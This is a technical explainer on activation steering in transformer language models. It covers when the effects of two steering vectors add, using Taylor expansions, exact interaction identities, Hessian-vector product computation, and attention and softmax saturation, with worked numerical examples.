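# Local linearity of steering effects at small intervention strengths

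## Steering vectors, coefficients and what it means for two effects to add

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it. While the model processes text, added code adds a fixed vector to the activations that one layer passes to the next. This can make the output more cheerful, for example, or make the model less likely to refuse a request. Users often want two such changes at once, and the obvious way to get both is to add both vectors. The combined effect is sometimes close to the sum of the two separate effects and sometimes far from it, depending largely on the size of the vectors and the model's architecture.

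### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. In a mid-sized model, this vector is a few thousand numbers long. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream does no processing itself.

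The computation happens in the transformer blocks, each of which has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head scores the current position against itself and all earlier ones, then turns the scores into weights with softmax, a function that exponentiates each number in a list and divides the results by their sum (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The head then adds a weighted mixture of those positions' vectors, after a linear map, to the current position's stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix.

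Modern models normalize the residual stream before attention and again before the MLP. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both remove the stream's overall length. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

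Adding vectors and multiplying them by fixed matrices are linear operations, so applying them to the sum of two inputs gives the sum of the two outputs. Softmax, normalization and the MLP's activation function do not have this property.

### Making a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) runs a model on "Love" and on "Hate", records the residual stream at the same layer each time, and subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream while the model processes a third prompt. When that prompt was "I hate you because…", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

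One pair of prompts carries a good deal besides the intended contrast, such as the quirks of the particular words. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore averages over hundreds of pairs, and adds the result at every token position after the prompt. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes this recipe as

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation at a chosen layer when question i comes with the answer that shows the behavior, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation when the same question comes with the opposite answer. The pairs are a convenience. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so two unpaired piles of text serve as well. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use 500 generated texts on each side. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their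 Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed directions along which activations vary in neutral text.

Whatever its origin, the vector enters the model in the same way:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and α is the coefficient, also called the intervention strength. A negative α reverses the direction of the intervention.

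### Effects, additivity and the four runs

Two steering vectors, u and v, have coefficients α and β. The output measure F is a single number computed from what the model produces. A common choice is the log-odds between two answer tokens, which equals the difference of their logits. Raj instead uses the probability of whichever of two answers matches the behavior, averaged over questions. F(α,β) is the measure's value with both vectors applied, and F(0,0) is its value in the unsteered run.

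The effect of an intervention is the change in F from the unsteered run. Two effects are additive when the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones. The interaction is the amount by which this fails:

I(α,β) = F(α,β) − F(α,0) − F(0,β) + F(0,0)

Measuring it takes four runs of the model on the same text. The values below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Added to the stream | F (log-odds) | Effect |
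|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | nothing | −1.0 | – |
| u alone | αu | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| v alone | βv | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Both | αu + βv | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The vectors' separate effects sum to 2.7, but their joint effect is 2.1, so the interaction is −0.6.

The four runs must differ only in the vectors added. This is easy when F is a score for a fixed token after a fixed text. It is harder when the model writes freely, because the runs soon produce different texts and F has to be an average over many samples. The result holds only for the coefficients tested, so an interaction near zero at small α and β is no evidence about the interaction at large ones.

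Averaging over prompts can also hide interactions, because +0.6 on one prompt and −0.6 on another cancel. The root mean square avoids this by squaring the values before averaging them and then taking the square root. *PRISM* (2026) uses it in a related setting, where a language model acting as a judge is instructed to give more or less weight to two properties of a text. Across 15 pairs of properties and all four combinations of more and less weight, the root mean square of the interaction was 0.30 times that of the main effects under mild wording and 0.34 times under standard wording. These figures do not carry over to steering vectors because they come from instructions, but the interaction is calculated from the same contrast of four scores, up to a constant factor.

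Additivity is easy to confuse with proportionality, but effects can add without being proportional to their coefficients. If F(α,β) = α² + β, doubling α quadruples the first effect, yet the interaction is zero everywhere. The first-order approximation, which predicts effects from the slope of F at the unsteered activation, implies both properties, so a failure of proportionality suggests that additivity may fail too but doesn't prove it.

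A side effect is the effect of one vector on a second measure. For example, a vector for flattery may also change how often the model refuses. Two runs are enough to detect a side effect, and even large side effects can add perfectly. Raj measured 1,176 such cross-effects among seven behaviors in four models. The cosine similarity of two vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) had a weak rank correlation with the signed cross-effect (0.29) and almost none with its absolute size (0.04).

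### Where the sum is exact

If we add both vectors at the same layer and position, the stream there becomes h + αu + βv, so the change is exactly αu + βv. This is true by construction at any strength, so we learn nothing about the model from it. If we add u at layer 10 and v at layer 20, the change in the stream at layer 20 is still exactly βv plus the change that αu has produced by that layer.

The claim that matters concerns what comes afterwards. The two vectors travel on through the residual stream, but every later block also receives the altered stream and adds a different output in response. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits for one vector in a form that keeps these contributions apart. Extended to two vectors it reads

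logits = LN(h + αu + βv + R(α,β)) Wᵀ

where LN is the final normalization, W is the unembedding matrix and R is everything that the later blocks add. The terms αu and βv sum exactly. R need not split into a part due to u and a part due to v, because both vectors pass through the same softmax and the same MLP functions. Even if R did split, the final normalization would still act on the total. For a single vector, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that R stays bounded however large α becomes. A response proportional to α could not do that, so proportionality in the later blocks must break down somewhere unless they ignore the vector altogether. The proof leaves open how soon this happens.

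### Why a coefficient of 1 means nothing by itself

The size of an intervention depends on both the coefficient and the length of the vector it multiplies. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* usually searches coefficients from 3 to 20 on raw differences. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) first scales every vector to length one, so α is the length of the added vector. The same coefficient, such as 5, therefore describes different interventions in the two papers.

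Steering vectors of equal length can still differ in size relative to the stream they are added to, because the stream's norm (its length) varies too. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this norm growing with depth in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the same raw coefficient displaced the stream by 0.12 to 0.27 of its norm across the Qwen3 family, with no clear trend by model size. With the raw coefficient and layer fixed, larger models appeared steadily easier to steer. That trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected the units, the output measure, or the choice of layer and strength.

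The better convention is to state strength relative to the stream. Raj defines

η = ‖αv‖ / r

where r is the average norm of the unsteered stream at that layer. Sofroniew and colleagues report strengths in the same way. At 0.5, their "blissful" vector raised the model's preference for the steered activities by 212 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess.

The stream's full norm is usually too large to be a convenient unit for steering strength. In the layers that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered, the stream had norms of about 244 to 391 and the difference-of-means vectors had norms of 33 to 59, so adding one full norm would have pushed the stream roughly seven times further than any contrast in the data. When two vectors are added together, the report should also include their joint displacement, ‖αu + βv‖ / r. If each vector has η = 0.2, the joint displacement is 0.28 when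 they are perpendicular and 0.4 when they point the same way. Steering with both vectors therefore usually pushes the stream further than steering with either one alone.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each addition by the norm of the current activation at that token instead of by an average. This works well for one vector. With two, if the code adds u first and then scales v by the norm of the activation already steered by u, the length of the second addition depends on the first. The combined change is then no longer exactly the sum of the two separate changes, even at the site where the vectors are added. Scaling by a fixed average norm avoids this problem.

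Relative units make displacements comparable, but not necessarily their effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the size of the added vector scaled with the norm of the residual stream, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The same grid of coefficients worked at layer 22 but produced incoherent text at layer 24.

### Activation patching as steering

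Interpretability researchers use a closely related intervention, activation patching, to find out which parts of a model matter for a task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. They then check how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

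Overwriting h with h′ is the same as adding h′ − h with a coefficient of 1, so patching is steering with a vector made for one pair of prompts. The definitions of effect and interaction apply unchanged. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from gradients, without running each patch. But when two patches are at different depths, the later patch erases whatever the earlier one changed at the later site, so the vector it adds is not the same as in the single-patch run.

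Heimersheim and Nanda also describe two toy circuits in which the effects of separate patches do not add. Suppose the output is correct only if components A and B are both correct, and both are wrong in the starting run. Repairing only one does nothing, while repairing both restores the output, so the separate effects are 0 and 0, the joint effect is 1, and the interaction is +1. If one correct component is enough, each repair alone has an effect of 1 and so does repairing both, so the interaction is −1. Backup attention heads, which take over when another head fails, behave somewhat like the second case.

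Patches and steering vectors can differ greatly in size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared them at one layer in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. The steering vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the median natural difference between a prompt with correct examples and one with scrambled examples. At full length, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of a reference patch through all later layers. Shrunk to the natural length, they produced 0.7% and 1.7%. In Qwen, a vector about 77 times as long had about 78 times the effect, which is close to proportional, while in Llama the effect grew nearly twice as fast as the length. With only two lengths measured, little is known about the curve between them, and Shih and colleagues picked settings where steering worked well. Still, these results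 suggest that a long vector does not always produce a curved response.

### What depends on the answer

Combining vectors by plain addition is common but often works poorly. *ORBIT* (2026) notes that vectors extracted separately differ in norm, so the longest can dominate the sum, and that the dominant vector changes from layer to layer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested several ways of combining vectors and found that every trait was expressed less clearly as more were added. With four traits, most methods produced no trait expression or negative expression. Neither result establishes an interaction. The same decline would occur with perfectly additive effects if each vector suppressed the others' traits, and only the four runs can distinguish the two explanations.

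Whether effects add determines how many settings a search has to test. Raj's search tries nine coefficients per vector, including zero. If the effects of five vectors add, 41 settings are enough: eight nonzero coefficients for each vector and one unsteered run. Adding the measured effects of the individual vectors then predicts the effect of any mixture. Otherwise, good results for each vector alone don't guarantee a good result for any mixture, and the same grid has 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations to test.

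## Why small effects add: the first-order calculation and its leading error

At small coefficients, the search that takes less compute is usually safe. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function of many inputs is close to a flat plane, and on a plane effects add exactly. Taylor's theorem makes this precise and gives the size of the leading error.

The theorem needs the output measure to vary smoothly with the residual stream. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that it does for transformers built from softmax, LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and the activation functions GELU or SwiGLU, which covers most current language models. ReLU, an older activation function, is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero. The measure itself must also be smooth, which allows log-odds between two fixed tokens but rules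 out a judge's yes-or-no verdict on a finished text.

### The expansion

Let f(z) be the output measure when the residual stream at the steered layer is z, so that F(α,β) = f(h + αu + βv). If the vectors go in at several token positions, h stands for the streams at all positions stacked into one long vector, and likewise u and v. Let g be the gradient of f at the unsteered h, which lists the slope of f for each entry of the stream, and let H be the Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives. Then

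F(α,β) = f(h) + α g·u + β g·v + ½α² uᵀHu + ½β² vᵀHv + αβ uᵀHv + cubic and higher terms

The number g·u is the slope of f in the direction of u, and uᵀHu is the rate at which that slope changes as the stream moves along u. The mixed term uᵀHv is the rate at which the slope along v changes as the stream moves along u. Because the Hessian is symmetric, it is also the rate at which the slope along u changes as the stream moves along v.

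The first-order approximation keeps only α g·u + β g·v. These two terms add, whatever the vectors are. To find what it misses about additivity, put the expansion into the definition of the interaction, F(α,β) − F(α,0) − F(0,β) + F(0,0). The constant cancels. So do the slope terms, because each also appears in a single-vector run. So do the squared terms ½α² uᵀHu and ½β² vᵀHv, for the same reason, and so does every higher power of α alone or β alone. What is left is

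I(α,β) = αβ uᵀHv + terms in α²β, αβ² and higher

Once both coefficients are small enough for the leading term to dominate, halving them therefore quarters the interaction. The separate effects only roughly halve, so the interaction's share of the total also roughly halves.

That last step assumes that the separate effects have nonzero slopes and don't cancel. If u raises the measure about as much as v lowers it, even a tiny interaction can be most of the joint effect. An extreme case is a pair of vectors with g·u = g·v = 0 and a nonzero mixed term. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) calls this first-order blindness. Gradients show no effect for either vector, however many gradients a researcher collects, and the effect appears only when both vectors are present. The circuit of Heimersheim and Nanda that needs two repairs at once has the same structure.

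### A worked example

Suppose the change in log-odds from the unsteered run is

F = α + 0.8β − 0.05α² − 0.025β² − 0.15αβ

The slopes are 1 and 0.8, and uᵀHv is −0.15. With equal coefficients, the effects are as follows.

| α = β | u alone | v alone | Sum | Joint effect | Interaction | Share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.394 | 0.881 | 0.844 | −0.038 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.775 | 1.725 | 1.575 | −0.150 | 9% |
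| 2 | 1.800 | 1.500 | 3.300 | 2.700 | −0.600 | 18% |
| 4 | 3.200 | 2.800 | 6.000 | 3.600 | −2.400 | 40% |

Each doubling of the strength multiplies the interaction by exactly four, because this function has no cubic terms. The interaction's share slightly more than doubles, because the separate effects also curve downwards.

At a strength of 0.5, few experiments would detect the discrepancy. At a strength of 4, v contributes 2.8 on its own but only 0.4 on top of u. The initial slope along v is 0.8 when α is 0 and falls by 0.15 for each unit of α, so it is 0.2 when α is 4. Beyond α ≈ 5.3 the initial slope would be negative, and adding v would lower the measure it normally raises.

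The first-order approximation is less accurate than the sum of measured effects. At strength 4, it predicts 7.2, twice the true effect of 3.6. Ignoring the interaction accounts for 2.4 of the excess, and ignoring the squared terms accounts for the other 1.2. Adding the effects of each vector measured alone at the intended strength removes the error from the squared terms but leaves the error from the interaction.

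### Why multiplication creates interaction

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, give a minimal example of where a mixed term comes from. A toy network copies a number x to two places and multiplies the copies, so its output is x². One intervention adds δ₁ to the number before the network copies it, which changes both factors. Another adds δ₂ to one of the copies. The effects are

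- δ₁ alone: 2xδ₁ + δ₁²
- δ₂ alone: xδ₂
- both: 2xδ₁ + δ₁² + xδ₂ + δ₁δ₂

If δ₁ is added to x before it is copied, δ₂ is added to one copy, and the two copies are then multiplied, the joint effect on the product exceeds the sum of the separate effects by δ₁δ₂. With x = 3, δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 2, the separate effects are 7 and 6, which sum to 13, and the joint effect is 15. The extra 2 arises because adding δ₂ to one copy makes each unit added to the other copy change the product by more.

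The first-order estimates at the starting point are 6 and 6, which omit the interaction. If we apply δ₂ first and recalculate the slope, the estimate for δ₁ becomes (2x + δ₂)δ₁ = 8. The total is then 14, and only δ₁² is missing. Ernst and colleagues use this idea in their steering method, repeatedly re-estimating effects as they choose which neurons to change and by how much. With 64 neurons, average accuracy across two groups of tasks and three models was 0.86 to 0.98 with this refinement, compared with 0.53 to 0.74 with the initial estimates and one shared strength. Not all of that gain comes from accounting for interactions, because the refinement also tunes each neuron's strength separately.

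A transformer contains many explicit products, especially in attention. Applying a curved function to a sum also produces product terms, such as the 2ab in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b².

### Linear, additive, or neither

The squared and mixed terms in the expansion are separate, so an effect such as α² + β² can be additive without being linear. The function αβ is linear in each coefficient when the other is held fixed, but it is not additive. When β = 0, it is flat in α. A straight dose-response curve for each vector alone is therefore no evidence that the two effects will add.

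The two properties are linked, however. Splitting one vector into two doses, α₁u and α₂u, gives a leading interaction of α₁α₂ uᵀHu, so a vector whose effect curves interacts with itself. A measure is additive for *every* pair of vectors only if it is a constant plus a linear function, so additivity in a nonlinear model can hold only for particular pairs.

Nor does it follow from the angle between the vectors. Cosine similarity depends on uᵀv, while the leading interaction depends on uᵀHv. Take a stream with two entries and a measure that curves only along the first, with second derivative 1. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their mixed term is 1. In general, the Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions eᵢ, each with its own curvature λᵢ, and

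uᵀHv = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·u)(eᵢ·v)

Two vectors interact strongly when both have a component along the same sharply curved direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated these curvatures in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the largest was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. Because the curvatures differ so much, a small shared component along a sharp direction can affect the interaction more than the overall angle between the vectors does.

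Changing the vectors can also create or remove an interaction in the same model. Erramilli demonstrates this with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers whose internal variables have known locations. His program detects the letter A followed by B. The computation is additive when it is described with a variable for "AB detected". When it is described only with "previous token is A" and "current token is B", additive features explain about half of the detector's variance, and including products of features explains all of it. Two steering vectors that each supply half of a condition will therefore probably interact, while a single vector for the completed condition would not have to.

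#### Cross-talk

Cross-talk is a side effect on the other vector's target, and like any side effect, it can be perfectly additive. Suppose that per unit of coefficient, the politeness vector raises politeness by 1.0 and refusal by 0.3, and the refusal vector raises politeness by 0.2 and refusal by 0.8. If these slopes stay fixed, both measures are additive, and we can correct the unwanted movement by solving two linear equations. Raising politeness by 1 without changing refusal takes coefficients of about 1.08 for the politeness vector and −0.41 for the refusal vector.

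Interaction is harder to correct because it changes the slopes. The slope of 0.3 might become 0.5 when the other vector is added, and coefficients calculated from the separate runs would then not produce the intended effects.

Erramilli deliberately produced cross-talk in a small transformer trained on the output of two independent random processes, a setup in which the correct belief about each process can be calculated exactly. He steered the belief about one process, using a direction and an estimate that each included half a part of the other process's. The error in the target belief fell from 25.02 to 4.81, close to the 3.56 he reached with an exact target-only estimate, but unwanted movement in the other belief rose from 0.037 to 0.079. A mixed direction would have this effect even in a perfectly linear model, so the result is evidence of cross-talk, not of interaction.

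### The exact interaction

The expansion uses the Hessian only at the unsteered activation and drops the higher-order terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an exact identity for activation patching, where one displacement is the change in a component's output and the other is the change in everything that bypasses the component. The proof uses only the four corner values, so it applies unchanged to two steering vectors.

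Let s and t run from 0 to 1, and let G(s,t) = f(h + sαu + tβv). The points h + sαu + tβv fill a parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. The interaction is

I = [G(1,1) − G(0,1)] − [G(1,0) − G(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of u with v fully present, and the second is the effect of u without v. Each effect equals the slope in s, integrated from s = 0 to s = 1. The difference between the slopes at t = 1 and t = 0 equals the mixed second derivative, integrated over t. Therefore

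I(α,β) = αβ uᵀH̄v

where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the whole parallelogram. The leading term in the expansion has the same form, with H at the unsteered corner in place of the average. In the worked example the Hessian is constant, so the two agree at every strength.

Replacing the average with the worst case gives a bound:

|I(α,β)| ≤ ‖αu‖ ‖βv‖ max ‖H(z)‖

The maximum is taken over all points z in the parallelogram, and ‖H(z)‖ is the largest absolute curvature at z along any unit vector. Halving the length of either displacement halves the first part of the bound and can also lower the maximum, because the region shrinks. The bound is usually far larger than the actual error because it is calculated as if both displacements pointed along the most sharply curved direction.

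Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for zero interaction: one of the displacements is zero, or the measure is additively separable over the parallelogram, meaning it equals a function of s plus a function of t. A constant plus a linear function qualifies, and so does α² + β². The interaction can also vanish by accident, when positive mixed curvature in one part of the parallelogram cancels negative mixed curvature in another. In that case, zero interaction at one pair of coefficients does not imply zero interaction at smaller ones. Additivity holds throughout a range only if uᵀHv is zero at every point in it.

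The opposite mistake is to read zero curvature at the start as safety. The function α²β² has no mixed curvature at α = β = 0, and its interaction is 0.06 when both coefficients are 0.5 and 16 when both are 2. How far the leading term can be trusted depends on how quickly the Hessian changes. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, the leading term is off by no more than

½ L ‖αu‖ ‖βv‖ (‖αu‖ + ‖βv‖)

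Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, make the same assumption for single patches. They tested the resulting bound by estimating L from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The bound held for 82% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B. It would always hold with the true L, so in the remaining cases the three points probably missed the fastest changes.

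In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scaled one displacement while holding the other fixed. They found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the scaled displacement, as the identity predicts when the average curvature is steady.

### Vectors at different layers

Suppose u goes in at layer 10 and v at layer 20. Let T be the computation that turns the stream at layer 10 into the stream at layer 20, and let f now be the measure as a function of the stream at layer 20. Then

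F(α,β) = f(T(h + αu) + βv)

By the chain rule, the leading interaction is αβ (Ju)ᵀHv, where J is the Jacobian of T and H is the Hessian of f at layer 20. For small α, adding αu at the earlier layer changes the activation at layer 20, where v is added, by approximately αJu.

The result also holds exactly. Let d be the displacement that αu produces at layer 20. The interaction is then β dᵀH̄v, where H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram at layer 20. The layers between the two sites can enlarge, shrink or redirect u, and can make its own effect arbitrarily nonlinear, but only the computation after the later site can create an interaction. If v is added after the last block, the interaction can come only from the final normalization and the output measure.

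The chain rule also separates the curvature of the measure from that of the network. Azizi and colleagues use as their measure the negative log-probability of a target token, and split its Hessian into two parts. Applied to a pair of vectors at one site, with J now the Jacobian from that site to the logits, the split is

uᵀHv = (Ju)ᵀ C (Jv) + Σⱼ cⱼ uᵀHⱼv

Here C is the curvature of the measure as a function of the logits, cⱼ is the measure's slope with respect to logit j, and Hⱼ is the Hessian of logit j. The term with C can be nonzero even if the network is linear up to the logits, and Azizi and colleagues expect it to dominate. The log-odds between two tokens are a difference of logits, so for them this term is exactly zero. Curvature measured on log-probabilities is therefore a poor guide to the interaction in log-odds.

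The network's curvature cannot be estimated from the steered site alone either. Zhang and Wang compared the second derivative of the output with that of the activation function at the patched neuron. Across three model families, the output's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of the output's curvature comes from computation downstream of the neuron.

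### More than two vectors

With k vectors at one site, the expansion has one slope term and one squared term for each vector, plus one mixed term for each of the k(k−1)/2 pairs. Five vectors make 10 pairs, and 64 make 2,016.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of vectors, so interactions that are negligible for two vectors can matter for more. Suppose each vector has an effect of 1 and each pair has an interaction of −0.05. The total interaction is then 2.5% of the summed effects for two vectors and 10% for five, which form ten pairs. The interactions accumulate this way because they all have the same sign. If the signs vary, much of the total cancels.

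Three vectors can also have a three-way interaction, which is their joint effect minus their separate effects and their three pairwise interactions. Its leading term is αβγ times a third derivative, so halving all three coefficients divides that term by eight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of any set of patches equals the sum of the separate effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more, up to a sign convention. Five patches have 26 such subsets. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interacting features in image classifiers, first finds strong pairs with the Hessian, then grows them into larger sets. This search could miss a group with no strong pairs.

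For steering at small coefficients, it is usually sensible to include interactions between pairs of vectors and ignore those among larger groups. In the search over five vectors and nine coefficients, 41 runs were enough if effects were perfectly additive. If each pairwise interaction is proportional to αβ and larger groups have negligible interactions, one joint run per pair is enough to estimate its constant. The ten pairs then add only ten runs, for a total of 51.

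### Computing the mixed term

The Hessian at one position of a model whose stream has 4,096 entries has almost 17 million entries, but the interactions can be computed without building it. The product Hu is a vector of the same length as u, and its dot product with any v gives uᵀHv, the leading interaction between u and v. A single Hessian-vector product is therefore enough to find the leading interaction of u with every other vector at that site. The dot product of Hu with u gives the curvature along u.

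One way to calculate Hu is to run a backward pass to get the gradient g, then differentiate the number g·u. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass, and measured 2.8 times on Pythia-410M, a small open model. JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook* describes this method and a more efficient one that combines forward and backward differentiation. In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues note that in theory calculating Hu takes the same order of computation as calculating a gradient, and set out to show that standard software achieves this in practice.

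Azizi and colleagues avoid the second differentiation. They compute the gradient at two nearby points and take

Hu ≈ [∇f(h + εu) − ∇f(h − εu)] / 2ε

with ε = 0.01. Forty rounds of this, averaged over 12 prompts, took about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card for their 7- to 8-billion-parameter models. That is about a second per averaged product.

For k vectors, k products cover every pair. Zhang and Wang say that measuring all the pairwise terms would take a number of products proportional to the square of the number of components, but this seems too high for added vectors, because each product gives one vector's interactions with all the others. Vectors at other layers need no extra products, because the same backward pass can differentiate the slope along u with respect to an addition at each layer. If few pairs interact, fewer than k products may be enough. In an artificial system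 with 64 components and four nonzero terms among 2,080, Erramilli recovered the interacting pairs and predicted new responses well with one gradient and 12 to 24 products along mixed directions. He had built that system to be exactly quadratic, which made the task much easier than it would be in a transformer.

Without gradients, one can estimate uᵀHv from the four runs as I(α,β)/(αβ). Very small coefficients make this estimate sensitive to errors in the runs. If each run has an error of up to 0.001, the interaction may be off by up to 0.004. In the worked example, that is about a tenth of the interaction at coefficients of 0.5, but nearly three times it at 0.1. Erramilli derives the corresponding trade-off for slopes, where large interventions add curvature error and small ones magnify noise.

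Gradient methods largely avoid the noise, but a Hessian-vector product at the unsteered activation gives only the local curvature. The averaged-Hessian identity suggests computing the product at the center of the parallelogram, h + ½αu + ½βv, which takes little extra compute. This also captures the α²β and αβ² terms, and it happens to be exact for α²β², where the local estimate is zero. However, the center depends on the pair and the coefficients, so one product no longer works for every partner of u. A reasonable procedure is to screen the candidates with Hu at the unsteered activation, then compute the product at the center for the pairs that someone intends to use.

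## Attention: products of queries and keys, and softmax saturation

The Hessian gives the size of an interaction but doesn't show which part of the model causes it. Attention is an obvious candidate, because two steering vectors can interact in a head's scores, in the softmax that turns the scores into weights, and in the product of the weights and the value vectors.

### The query-key product

For the current token, a head computes a query q = Qx, where x is the normalized stream at that position and Q is a learned matrix. Each position j up to the current one supplies a key kⱼ = Kxⱼ and a value yⱼ = Vxⱼ. The scores, weights and output are

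sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

output = Σⱼ pⱼ yⱼ

where d is the number of entries in the query. Suppose for now that normalization does nothing, so adding αu + βv to the stream at every position adds the same vector to every x. The query and all the keys then change together, and the score becomes

√d sⱼ = q·kⱼ + α(Qu·kⱼ + q·Ku) + β(Qv·kⱼ + q·Kv) + α² Qu·Ku + β² Qv·Kv + αβ(Qu·Kv + Qv·Ku)

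The last term is an interaction that arises before softmax. It combines the change one vector makes to the query with the change the other makes to the key. Its size depends on the head's matrices, so it can be large in one head and zero in another.

The squared terms have the same origin. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with single numbers in place of vectors. The input is 3, the query is 4 times the input and the key is 5 times the input, so their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the slope predicts a fall of 360 because it counts the full loss twice, once through the query and once through the key. If the input falls by only a tenth, the slope predicts a fall of 36, close to the true 34.2. Edin and colleagues correct the double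 counting by halving the gradient. This is exact when the input is set to zero, but it predicts a fall of only 18 for the small change, so it is the wrong correction for weak steering.

### Which product terms survive softmax

The attention weights depend only on differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The αβ term above is the same for every key, so it has no effect on the weights. The squared terms and the terms q·Ku and q·Kv cancel for the same reason. The remaining change to the score of key j is αQu·kⱼ + βQv·kⱼ, the sum of the separate shifts from u and v.

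*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that the constant vectors some models learn to add to their keys are redundant. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove that steering by adding one vector to all of a head's keys also has no effect.

Normalization and rotary position embeddings both break this cancellation. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states its version only for attention without normalization. With normalization, the same addition to the stream changes x by different amounts at different positions, because the stream vectors differ in length. Rotary position embeddings, which most current models use, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the product of a fixed query change and a fixed key change varies with the distance between the two tokens. Torop and colleagues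 leave these rotations out of their derivation for brevity.

The choice of positions matters even without these complications:

| Where the vectors go | αβ term in the scores | What the term does to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both at every position | The same for all keys | Nothing |
| Both at every position after the prompt | The same for later keys, zero for prompt keys | Moves weight between the prompt and the later text |
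| u at one earlier position, v at the current one | On the earlier position's key only | Changes the weight on that position |
| Both added directly to the queries | None | Nothing |

Contrastive Activation Addition, which steers every position after the prompt, belongs in the second row. Using two vectors together can move attention towards or away from the prompt, depending on the sign of the term, in a way that neither vector does alone.

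The cancellation also holds only in the first attention layer after the steered site. By the next layer, the outputs of the earlier heads and MLPs have changed differently at different positions, so the change in the residual stream is no longer the same at every position.

### The sigmoid example

Even when the score shifts add exactly, the weights generally don't. Suppose steering changes one key's score and leaves the others alone. Let x now stand for that score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The softmax formula then reduces to

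p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the attention weight. The slope is 0.25 when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, where the head is saturated.

Now let each of two steering vectors raise the score by 3. The table shows the change in the weight from three starting scores.

| Starting score | Starting weight | Slope's prediction for one push | One push | Both pushes | Interaction |
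|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.251 | 0.863 | +0.361 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.136 | 0.453 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.453 | 0.498 | −0.408 |

When the score starts at −4, the first push moves it onto the steep part of the curve, so the second raises the weight much more than it would have alone. When the score starts at 0, the first push takes the weight to 0.953, so the second can raise it only slightly. The combined effect of the same two pushes can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, depending on the prompt.

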